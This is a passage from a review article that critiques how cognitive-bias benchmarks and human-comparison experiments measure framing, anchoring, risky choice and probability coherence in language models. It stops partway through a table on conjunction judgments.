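The reversals are harder to reconcile with the results of Malberg and colleagues, who found clearly positive scores for framing and loss aversion with items from the same collection. Kraishan tested newer models, and training may have changed them, but the direction k could also explain the difference. In the framing items, the control version describes something positively and the treatment version describes it negatively, so a person's rating should fall from control to treatment. When k is +1, this fall gets a positive score from Malberg and colleagues, who subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, but a negative score from Kraishan, who subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer.

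Kraishan writes that positive scores always indicate the human direction, but also describes applying the benchmark's settings "as specified". If this meant keeping k unchanged, the apparent reversals would be ordinary human-like biases. The anchoring results might not be affected, because the full version of Malberg and colleagues' formula can measure each answer's distance from a reference value such as the anchor. It is unclear from the two papers whether Kraishan changed k, but the items and scores are published, so anyone could check whether the models rated the positive descriptions higher. Until someone does, the reversed framing effect is provisional.

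The finding that reasoning did not reduce the size of the effects does not depend on k, but the direction of a smaller trend does. As Claude and GPT-5.1 wrote more, their signed scores became slightly more negative, which Kraishan interprets as a drift away from human behaviour. With the opposite k, the same trend would be a drift towards human behaviour.

### Which biases belong in a benchmark

Malberg and colleagues started from a published list of 188 biases and counted how many management publications on Google Scholar mentioned each one. They kept the 30 most frequently mentioned biases that they could test and that did not duplicate one another. Anchoring appeared in 9,750 publications and framing in 451. These counts reflect how much people write about a bias, not how reliably it appears in experiments. Some counts also include other meanings of a word, such as "conservatism", which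 appeared in 10,600 publications. It is the tendency to revise beliefs too little, but also a term in politics and accounting. Knipper and colleagues were more selective and left out biases that researchers have not replicated robustly or whose causes are irrelevant to language models.

A paired test also needs two versions that should get the same answer, and several of Malberg and colleagues' pairs do not meet this condition. In the availability test, the treatment version adds a recent example of the outcome whose probability the model has to estimate. That example is evidence, so a somewhat higher estimate may be right. The optimism bias test asks how likely an event is to happen to someone else and then to the model itself. If the event were catching flu, a truthful model would give two very different answers. The information bias test, which produced the highest average of all, asks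 in one version how confident the model is about a plan and in the other whether it needs more information. A sensible manager could be confident in the plan and still want more information.

In the loss aversion test, the two versions differ only in the order of the options. One option is a certain gain, and the other is an even chance of winning a multiple of that amount or losing the amount itself. A model scores far from zero if it prefers the same option in both versions. A large score therefore shows a stable preference, whereas in the framing test it shows that the model was swayed by something irrelevant. In Kraishan's study, the five loss aversion items account for roughly a third of the average size of the effects, so part of the apparent susceptibility to bias is a consistent preference for one option.

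The test's standard for a rational choice is also doubtful. Malberg and colleagues require the multiple to be greater than 2 and describe the gamble as the better option on average, but that is true only if the multiple is greater than 3. Given a choice between $100 for certain and an even chance of winning $250 or losing $100, the gamble is worth only $75 on average. A model that maximised its expected payoff would take the $100, and the test would count it as loss-averse.

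Knipper and colleagues' test of representativeness, the bias on which the models they tested did worst, has a similar problem. In one example, you meet an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and boots and the other a shirt and dress trousers, and have to say which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the person in the shirt as biased because they treat both people as equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence about occupation. If electricians were 25 times as likely as therapists to wear overalls, and therapists at least as likely as electricians to wear a shirt, then by Bayes' rule the person in the shirt would be the therapist with a probability of at least 96%.

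In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the list of biases beyond the classic errors of judgment. They combined four existing datasets and tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on them. On the judgment questions, which come from Malberg and colleagues, the models' answers shifted by an average of 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. A second dataset tests whether a model's choice between two alternatives depends on which comes first, and it did in 30% to 66% of cases. A third consists of opinion survey questions, on which the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

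The fourth dataset describes ambiguous situations involving people from different social groups and asks questions that a stereotype would seem to answer. The correct response is that the answer cannot be determined, and the models gave it 83% to 91% of the time. The remaining responses were not all stereotypes, because the models often refused to answer. These questions measure prejudice about groups, not errors about probability or value. Huang and colleagues rank the four kinds of bias by strength, though they caution that the four scores are on different scales and so not directly comparable.

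There is a stronger case for including sensitivity to the order of options on the list, because it breaks the same norm as framing. But it is more useful as a separate check, since it can be mistaken for other biases. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, in September and October 2026. One task offered a choice between eliminating one risk completely and reducing the total harm by more. People often prefer to eliminate the single risk, which is called zero-risk bias. Jev chose to eliminate it in 0.4% of answers when that option came first, but in 34.4% when it came second. Testing only one order would have shown either almost no bias or a substantial one. Malberg and colleagues guard against this by reversing the options in a random half of their tests. Imperatrice and colleagues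 report the effect of order separately, and do not combine their tasks into a single bias score because the norms and answer formats differ.

### A human direction without human participants

The main weakness of most of these benchmarks is that no people answered the questions. Malberg and colleagues took the human direction for each bias from earlier publications, and Kraishan took it from Malberg and colleagues. Nobody knows how people would score on the marketing budget question, so an average of 0.39 for anchoring could be stronger or weaker than the human effect. Even the direction of the human effect is an assumption for any given item. In the experiments by Mellers and colleagues, adding or removing a single unrelated category was enough to create or remove a human error, and turning a classic experiment into a question about a manager's budget changes much more than that.

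Imperatrice and colleagues compared some of their results with published human results. In an earlier experiment, legal professionals threw dice before deciding on a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who threw a 3 gave 5.28 months on average, and those who threw a 9 gave 7.81. Jev's average sentence rose from 6.25 to 6.55 months for the same two numbers. A signed score would show anchoring in the human direction, but not that the shift was only about an eighth of the human one. The comparison is rough, because Jev only read about the dice and had to choose from a scale of 3 to 9 months.

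On the original framing task, the share of trials in which Jev chose the certain option fell only from 100% to 97%, compared with a 50-point fall among Tversky and Kahneman's students. But the probability Jev gave to the gamble rose by 34 points, so a benchmark that recorded only choices would have missed most of the framing effect.

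## Experiments that give people and models the same task

Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 compare models' answers with human answers, which most of the paired-prompt benchmarks lack. Two recruited new participants, and the other two used answers people gave in earlier experiments.

### Choosing between gambles

Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States choices between two gambles. Every choice came from one of three pairs:

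| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a loss version, in which the participant lost these amounts instead of winning them. Some questions stated the probabilities, while others gave only a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and varied the instructions, asking for the choice alone, for one sentence of explanation, or for a brief mathematical explanation. With these variations, each model answered 324 questions, while each person answered six.

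The ideal agent always takes the higher average payoff, so it chooses A in the first two pairs and B in the third, and makes the opposite choices when the amounts are losses.

Ge and colleagues plotted each model's correlation with the agent against its correlation with people. The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with the agent at 0.86 to 1. The leading conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) all correlated with it at below 0.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people, at 0.42. People correlated with the agent at only 0.14.

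A model's position on one axis limits its position on the other. If people correlate with the agent at h, and a model correlates with the agent at a, then the model's correlation with people can be at most

ah + √[(1 − a²)(1 − h²)]

With h at 0.14, the limit on how closely a model can match people is 0.14 if it matches the agent perfectly, 0.63 if it matches the agent at 0.86, and 0.93 if it matches the agent at 0.5. The most payoff-driven reasoning models therefore could not have resembled people on these questions. The conversational models could have, but none scored above 0.42.

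One reason is that the conversational models' answers changed a good deal with the order of the two options. People's answers changed much less, and in this respect people were closer to the reasoning models.

The human figures are noisy, which makes the models look somewhat less like people than they are. The 360 participants gave about 2,160 answers. If these were spread evenly over the 54 versions of the gambles in both orders, each version got about 20 answers in each order, and a share based on 20 answers has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. With that much noise, even a perfect simulation of people would correlate with the human figures at less than 1.

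A bigger limitation is that all 324 questions are variations on three pairs of gambles. On other pairs, people might agree with the agent much more often. The correlations also don't account for how much worse one option is than the other. In the first pair, the better option is worth only about 1% more, but choosing the worse one counts as much as giving up 500 in the second pair.

Three pairs are also too few to determine why people chose as they did. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the choices people made when they saw the probabilities. Both versions have a parameter for people's attitude to risk, where 1 is neutral and lower values mean more caution. It was 0.87 in one version, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 3.59, and 0.04 in the other, which would mean extreme caution. The two versions had the same mean squared error.

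The format of the gambles affected people and models differently. When people saw histories instead of probabilities, their choices moved closer to the agent's. With the same change, the choices of all the leading models moved away from the agent's and towards people's, and those of the conversational models moved by far the most. An experimenter who gives people one format and models the other could therefore make the two look more or less alike than they are.

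Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its mathematical counterpart, to find out what separates the two groups of models. In each family, the version trained for mathematical reasoning made choices closer to the agent's. They conclude that this training is the key difference. Results from Olmo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, suggest that the difference may arise during training on example answers. The model's conversational version started from an early copy of the reasoning version, and its choices had already diverged after the next round of this training. Later rounds made no systematic difference.

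### Framing with more to read

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested framing in its original sense, where the outcomes stay the same while the wording changes. They asked whether the effect shrinks when a model can first read more about the options. All six models answered without reasoning first.

Each of four scenarios put something different at risk: 600 people in an outbreak, $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, or 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saved a third for certain, and the risky option saved either all or none. One version of each scenario described the options by what would be saved, and another by what would be lost. Before choosing, a model could open some of seven information cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The limit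 was zero, two, three or four cards.

The models made 11,519 usable choices. The table shows the framing gap, which is how many percentage points more often a model chose the safe option when the scenario described gains than when it described losses. It covers only the original wordings, and each percentage is based on about 120 answers.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
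|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, every model had a gap in the human direction, from 27 to 79 points. With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without them. Chandramouli and Gernand had chosen 10 points as the smallest gap that matters in practice, and treated a gap as negligible only if its whole 95% interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only GPT-4.1's gap with four cards and Qwen3's with two passed this equivalence test. Ten of the other gaps were clearly too large to be negligible, and six were inconclusive.

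The gaps may have shrunk for reasons other than information making models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, which could have pushed models towards the safe option under both wordings. With cards, all six models chose that option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so such a push would mainly raise the percentage under loss wording and narrow the gap. The prompt also changed, because models with cards answered in two steps instead of one.

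Almost all of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths, the version closest to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Without the outbreak, neither model's gap with cards exceeded 3 points. The models may have recognised the famous problem or reacted to the explicit mention of deaths.

The human participants were 198 Penn State University students, who answered the four scenarios online in October 2026. When they had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios, a gap of 19 points before rounding (95% interval 8 to 30). When they had opened more cards, their choices showed no clear gap. Across all decisions, they chose the safe option 67% of the time in the gain scenarios and 56% in the loss scenarios.

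These gaps may not be framing effects. Every student saw the outbreak and the fund first, always worded as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, always worded as losses. People may be more cautious with lives than with municipal equipment, or care less by the fourth question. The students do seem to have lost interest, since they opened all four cards in 54% of the gain decisions but only 34% of the loss decisions. They also chose how many cards to open, reading each one before choosing the next, so the students who read more may just have been more careful. The models had to name all their cards in advance and nearly always took as many as they could.

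After opening two or more cards, students chose the safe option in about two-thirds of the gain decisions, while the models chose it almost every time. This difference is harder to attribute to the experiment's design. Even when a model's framing gap was as small as the students', its answers were distributed differently.

Whether the models were more biased than people depends on which group of people they are compared with. Without cards, all six models had a larger gap than the students' 19 points, but only four exceeded the 50-point gap in the original disease problem.

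### Clinical cases and doctors

Framing has practical consequences when a model advises on treatment. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (NEJM AI), tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on ten biases that affect medical decisions. Petrova (2025) describes the design in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. Each bias had one short clinical case in two versions. The model was prompted to answer both versions of every case as each of 500 invented clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience, gender and location. This produced 10,000 answers.

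Four of GPT-4's results show the range:

| Bias | Answer | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Recommends surgery for lung cancer | 75% (survival rates) | 12% (death rates) |
| Primacy (giving too much weight to what comes first) | Lists a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis | 100% (case opens with coughing up blood) | 26% (case opens with chronic lung disease) |
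| Hindsight | Rates the treatment as inappropriate | 85% (patient died) | 0% (patient recovered) |
| Base-rate neglect | Allows correctly for false positives in a screening test | 94% (common disease) | 93% (rare disease) |

GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases. Its framing gap was 63 points, compared with 34 among physicians in earlier research. Its biases were generally larger than those reported for practising clinicians. The exception was base-rate neglect, where the right answer requires a calculation that doctors often get wrong. The specialty and experience of the invented clinicians made no significant difference.

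Unlike GPT-4, Gemini showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case, and some of its biases were reversed. For example, it became less likely to order a test when pressed to do so. The GPT-4 result therefore does not hold for all language models of that period.

The comparison with doctors is less reliable than the comparison between the two versions of a case. Wang and Redelmeier used published results instead of recruiting doctors, and the 34-point gap came from doctors who were given a similar case at another time. Some of the 29-point difference between GPT-4 and the doctors could therefore come from the wording of the case or from changes in how doctors regard surgery.

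### A human-like average made of extreme answers

GPT-4's answers of 0% and 100% in single conditions are unlike those of a group of people, but pooling conditions can hide such extremes. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2019), using GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of people.

Respondents considered a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and estimated the chance that the man was the doctor. They then learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what percentage of doctors of that person's sex perform surgery, and what percentage of nurses of that sex do. The first estimate and these percentages determine, by Bayes' rule, what the second estimate should have been.

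Suppose someone thinks there is a 33% chance that the woman is the doctor, and that 30% of female doctors and 2% of female nurses perform surgery. On learning that the woman performed surgery, this person should think it

(0.33 × 0.30) / (0.33 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.02) ≈ 0.88

likely that she is the doctor. Someone who thinks that no nurses perform surgery should put the chance at 100%, whatever the first estimate was.

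Each model gave 420 sets of answers, which Vitali and Banaji compared with those of 294 people from the original experiment. Overall, the models' second estimates were close to the correct ones, as people's were. But in 99% to 100% of their answers, the models said that 0% of nurses perform surgery, whereas people tended to think that some do.

The order of the questions made a large difference to Claude's answers. When Claude gave the percentages for doctors and nurses first, all 210 of its second estimates were 100%. When it gave the percentages last, these estimates varied, with a median of 95%. Pooling the two orders produces a spread of high estimates that looks more human than the uniform answers from the first order. The order also affected GPT-4o strongly and people more weakly.

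The belief that nurses never perform surgery also makes the test easier, because the first estimate then has no effect on the correct answer. A model could ignore how many doctors are men and still be right. The models' good results are therefore weak evidence that they combine base rates with new information, which is what the task is meant to measure.

The "hypocrisy" in the title concerns how respondents judge someone else. In a pilot study, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and a Person X thinks the man is more likely to be a doctor. Respondents rated this opinion from 1 to 7 on how intelligent, accurate, fair and just it was. The table gives the average of the four ratings:

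| | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Gave the lowest rating on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.75 | 2.28 | 1.41 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.81 | 0.33 | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 99.5% |

GPT-4o's median was close to the human one, but its ratings varied less than a quarter as much. A second pilot study asked about other jobs. People disapproved less of Person X when the job was butcher or firefighter than when it was doctor, and their disapproval was not statistically significant for construction workers. Both models disapproved strongly every time, so reporting only that models disapprove, as people do, would miss this difference.

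In the main experiment, respondents first said whether a man or a woman was more likely to be an airline pilot, and then rated Person X's opinion about the doctors. The median ratings were 3 to 4 for people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemn others for reasoning they use themselves, and do so more harshly than people do.

Part of this result has another explanation. Both models answered in the first experiment that nurses never perform surgery. If that is true, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery must both be doctors, so Person X is wrong and a model that rates the opinion as inaccurate is being consistent. People who thought that some nurses perform surgery did not have this justification. This does not explain why the models also rated the opinion as unfair, though a model could reasonably think it unfair to doubt a woman's profession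 without evidence.

### Does reasoning remove the framing effect?

Ge and colleagues found that framing hardly affected reasoning models. Kraishan's study, *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that reasoning models were no less biased than ordinary ones. The choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 as reasoning models.

Most of it may come from what each study means by framing. Kraishan describes the same thing in positive or negative terms. Ge and colleagues turn gains into losses, which changes the outcomes themselves. Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are not two descriptions of one event. Their score for a pair of gambles is

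frame consistency = 1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

averaged over all questions. Here p(gain) is how often a model chooses an option when the amounts are gains, and p(loss) is how often it chooses the same option when they are losses. A model gets the highest score if it reverses its choice when the gains become losses. Three ways of choosing between the 80% chance of 5,000 and the certain 3,500 illustrate this:

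| Way of choosing | Takes the gamble with gains | Takes the gamble with losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average payoff | Always | Never | 1 |
| Avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses | Never | Always | 1 |
| Avoids risk every time | Never | Never | 0 |

The second row is the usual human pattern, which explains the framing effect in prospect theory, and it gets a perfect score. The third row gets the worst possible score, although always avoiding risk is consistent and can be rational under expected utility theory. High scores for reasoning models may therefore mean only that the models calculate the average payoffs and choose accordingly, which fits their high correlations with the agent. This also makes it less surprising that people's choices appeared less sensitive to framing than those of conversational models.

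Calculation can solve Ge and colleagues' gambles but not Kraishan's framing items, so reasoning might remove only the errors that arithmetic can correct. Results from medicine are compatible with this but do not test it directly. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* tested reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten scenarios. One model reduced six of the ten biases. Across the models, hindsight bias persisted, as did the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option changes the choice between the others. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning versions on 1,273 clinical cases and found that reasoning did not consistently protect against bias.

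Alternatively, training may matter more than the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Ge and colleagues compared models with different training, but did not switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Kraishan did so with GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that reasoning did not reduce bias. Both results would make sense if mathematical training changes how a model chooses, whether or not it then reasons at length. Ge and colleagues' tests of different prompts also give little support to the idea that writing more helps. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the agent, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them partly back. Running GPT-5.1 on the gambles with its reasoning switched off would test whether training explains the results.

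The amount of reasoning may matter too. GPT-5.1 reasoned only briefly in Kraishan's study. Ge and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens per answer but do not report how many the models used. The particular questions could also explain some of the conflict, since one study used only five framing items and the other only three pairs of gambles.

Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to framing. But that finding is about changing gains into losses, so it does not show what reasoning models do when only the words change. The disease problem would be a good test. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a model that calculates this still has to pick one, and the wording could affect its choice.

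### What makes a human baseline sound

Researchers who recruit new participants can give people and models exactly the same questions at about the same time. Older data can be nearly as good if the individual answers are available. Vitali and Banaji had the answers from Cao and colleagues' participants, kept the original wording as far as possible, and used the same mix of question orders. They could therefore compare whole distributions and run the same statistical tests on people and models. Their remaining problem is the age of the data, since people may now think differently about gender and professions than they did before 2019. A published percentage from a similar case, like the physicians' 34-point gap, allows only a rough comparison.

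The participants also have to represent the people the claim is about. Ge and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants. That sample suits a claim about ordinary American adults better than students from one university would, but neither group would show whether a model is more biased than a doctor. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* compared models' answers with those of 2,507 physicians and found differences in all ten scenarios. Even the model that reduced six biases gave inflexible answers, and a score for bias alone would have counted that inflexibility as an improvement.

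Incentives are difficult to match between people and models. Ge and colleagues paid people well for their time, but the instructions only asked them to choose the option they preferred and did not mention winning or losing the amounts in the gambles. People might choose differently if $3,500 were really at stake. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, human participants could give Person X up to 30 cents of real money. Claude gave nothing and GPT-4o gave about 14 cents, although neither model had real money to give. Using hypothetical stakes for both groups makes the comparison fairer but shows less about how people behave when the outcome matters to them.

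Paid participants can also rush. Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis without people who averaged less than eight seconds per question, and the results did not change significantly. Chandramouli and Gernand removed 14 students who finished in less than a third of the median time.

Text can favour a model even when people read the same words. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that written cases put doctors at a disadvantage because they have to work from another clinician's summary. This is a serious objection to claims that models diagnose better than doctors. It matters less for bias effects, which researchers measure by subtracting the results for one version of a case from the results for another. Both versions are written summaries, so much of the disadvantage should cancel out.

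The order of questions is the easiest problem to avoid. Chandramouli and Gernand could have shuffled the scenarios for each student and worded two at random as gains and the other two as losses. The same 198 students would then have made 396 decisions under each wording. That is enough to estimate the average framing effect to within about 7 percentage points, without bias from the scenarios' topics or the students' declining interest.

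## Probability and causal judgments tested for coherence

Nobody can look up the correct probability that a Democrat will win Ohio in 2028. But a researcher can ask a model several related questions and check whether its answers fit together. Suppose the model gives the Democrat a 40% chance of winning Ohio, a 50% chance of winning Michigan and a 30% chance of winning both. The chance of winning at least one of the two must then be 60%, because adding 40% and 50% counts the cases in which the Democrat wins both twice. In general,

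P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

where "A or B" includes the case in which both happen. If the model answers 70% instead of 60%, the left side comes to −0.10. At least one of the four answers must then be wrong, though the test doesn't identify which.

The conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), is a weaker test. The answers 40%, 50%, 30% and 70% satisfy it but break the identity. Answers that obey all the rules of probability are *coherent*, but they can still be inaccurate. For example, a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain in the Sahara tomorrow and a 10% chance of no rain is coherent but almost certainly wrong.

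### Four models and 24 pairs of events

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied this test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. They wrote 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as rainy and cold, and half concerned political and social changes, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. For each pair they asked for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of each one without the other. They combined the answers into eight identities, all of which should equal zero. Three examples show how such identities differ:

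| Identity | Terms added | Terms subtracted | Value if every answer is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

When people answer such questions, the identities with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms average close to zero. Those with one extra added term have a positive average, and those with two extra average about twice as high. All four models showed this pattern. The deviations were smaller in the larger models, but no model was perfectly coherent.

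As Zhu and Griffiths note, someone who answered 50% to every question would produce the same pattern. The pattern therefore indicates that answers are too close to the middle of the scale. Satisfying the first identity in the table is also weak evidence of good reasoning, since a model that ignored the questions and always answered 50% would satisfy it exactly.

### How random errors produce a one-sided bias

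Probability estimates can drift towards the middle of the scale without any faulty rule of thumb. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) explained this drift in people's estimates by random error. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, used the idea to build a simple model of memory. In the model, a person estimates how often something happens by counting the remembered occasions on which it did, but misreads each memory with a small probability d.

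Suppose someone remembers 100 days, 5 of them stormy, and d is 0.1. On average this person counts 4.5 of the stormy days correctly and mistakes 9.5 of the 95 calm days for stormy ones, and so reports 14%. The errors are random, but they don't cancel out, because there are many more calm days to misread than stormy ones. For an event with probability P,

average report = (1 − 2d)P + d

When d is 0.1, a belief of 5% becomes 14%, a belief of 95% becomes 86%, and a belief of 50% does not change.

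The formula also explains the pattern in the identities. Each term contributes one d, so the d's cancel when an identity has two added terms and two subtracted terms. One extra added term leaves d, and two leave 2d. In their experiments with people, Costello and Watts found that the balanced identities were very close to zero, even though the separate estimates were biased. The model also explains why people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole. With five parts that cannot occur together, the total is 4d higher than the estimate for the whole, or 40 percentage points when d is 0.1.

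Noise often makes single reports violate the conjunction rule, even when the average reports obey it. If P(A and B) is no higher than P(B), the average reports keep that order. Suppose a person with 100 memories believes that B has a probability of 10% and "A and B" a probability of 8%. With the noise rate d at 0.1, the average reports are 18% and 16.4%, but single reports typically differ from their averages by about 3 points. The report for "A and B" will then be the higher one about 31% of the time, and a researcher would count each of these cases as a conjunction fallacy although the person's beliefs are coherent.

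Repeated draws can distinguish noise from a true conjunction bias. If the researcher asked each question 25 times and compared the averages, noise alone would break the rule only about 3% of the time, whereas a true bias would remain however many draws the researcher took. Averaging doesn't remove the drift towards the middle, because the average of many noisy reports of a 5% belief is still 14%. To correct for this drift, the researcher can estimate d from an identity with an extra added term and reverse the formula, which gives (0.14 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.05.

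Noise of this kind cannot explain every conjunction fallacy. If the averages obey the rule, single answers should break it no more than about half the time, but 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's students broke it on the Linda problem. *Noisy probability judgment, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality* (Crupi and Tentori, 2016) challenges the noise account on experimental grounds. One can rescue the theory by assuming that people make more errors with combined events. In the example above, raising d from 0.1 to 0.15 for "A and B" alone would lift its average report to 20.6%, above the 18% for B. But allowing a different error rate for each type of question makes the theory harder to refute.

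Zhu and Griffiths prefer another explanation, the Bayesian sampler. In this theory a person recalls N examples and combines them with a mild prior assumption that the probability is near 50%, whose strength is β. The average estimate is

[N / (N + 2β)] × P + β / (N + 2β)

With eight examples and β = 1, this is 0.8P + 0.1, which is also what the noise model gives when d = 0.1. Average answers therefore cannot distinguish between the two theories.

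The spread of repeated answers might help distinguish the sampler from the noise model. When Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times at temperature 1, the models' answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least near 0% or 100%, as people's do. The sampler predicts this pattern, while the simplest version of the noise model predicts the same spread everywhere. But almost any process would give less varied answers near the ends of the scale, where there is less room to vary. Zhu and Griffiths accept that their data do not clearly distinguish the theories. They favour the sampler because predicting the next word can be written mathematically as a form of Bayesian inference, but this analogy doesn't show that a language model recalls examples.

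### GPT-5 in the place of 553 Americans

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5's answers with those people had given to the same questions in an earlier experiment. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Americans had judged how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win various states and combinations of states. For each of 553 participants, Imannezhad and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as a person of the same age, gender, education and home state who did not yet know the result. GPT-5 gave 78 answers in each role.

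| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" judgments that broke the conjunction rule | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of these in which "A and B" exceeded both A and B | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" judgments that were lower than A or B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 100% when adding the two candidates' chances in one state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average distance from 100% when adding the four possible outcomes in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |

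Noise alone can hardly explain the human figures. Someone who answered 50% to everything would give the four combinations a total of 200%, which is 100 points too high, and reading errors cannot make the average error larger than that. People's totals were off by 125 points on average, so they must also have overestimated the combinations for some other reason.

GPT-5's violations are harder to interpret. The 18.8% figure includes excesses of any size, whether one point or 40, and GPT-5's were mostly small. The model answered at temperature 1, so random variation between nearly equal probabilities could have caused some of the violations. Imannezhad and colleagues argue against this explanation because GPT-5's probabilities added up to 100% almost perfectly.

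The design made near-perfect totals easy, however. GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. After giving Trump 60% in Ohio, it could read that answer and give Biden 40%. When it later judged combinations of states, it could no longer see most or all of its answers about single states. Human participants also answered the six questions in one block and still missed by 25 points, so the comparison with people is still valid. But the totals do not show how coherent GPT-5 would be if it answered each question without seeing its other answers.

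The two kinds of violation were almost perfectly correlated across GPT-5's 553 roles (0.97), but unrelated among people (0.03). Imannezhad and colleagues see a resemblance to an early quantum theory of human judgment, in which thinking about one event changes how a person judges the next. Ordinary algebra could also produce the correlation. If a set of answers obeys the identity at the start of this section, then

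P(A and B) − P(B) = P(A) − P(A or B)

and every violation of the conjunction rule comes with an equal violation of the rule for "or". For example, the answers 60% for A, 20% for B, 25% for both and 55% for either satisfy the identity. "Both" is 5 points too high compared with B, and "either" is 5 points too low compared with A. Imannezhad and colleagues do not report this identity for GPT-5. Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018), in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, had already used identities in four experiments to test the noise and quantum theories against each other in people, and researchers could use the same method on GPT-5's answers.

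GPT-5's training data probably included the result of the 2020 election, so Imannezhad and colleagues repeated the test with a 2028 election between unnamed candidates. Violations of the conjunction rule fell from 18.8% to 12.9%, so knowledge of the result does not explain the low rate. The rate also depended strongly on which states the questions were about, so neither figure is a fixed property of GPT-5.

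Coherent answers can also differ from human answers in their spread. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) collected judgments from 25 to 30 people on each of 210 everyday inferences. People gave graded, varied answers, and eight reasoning models consistently failed to reproduce the distribution of those answers.

### Conjunctions and base rates in newer models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, a November 2026 study by An-Sheng Jhang, tested more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang wrote 20 character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. In one of them, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and notes every bird species he sees. The models judged how likely he was to belong to a birdwatching club (A), to drive a long-haul truck (B), and to do both. They gave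 these estimates either in separate prompts, without seeing their other answers, or together in one prompt.

The table gives the average of P(A and B) − P(B) in percentage points, with 95% intervals. A positive average breaks the conjunction rule.

| Model | Asked separately | Asked together |
|---|---|---|
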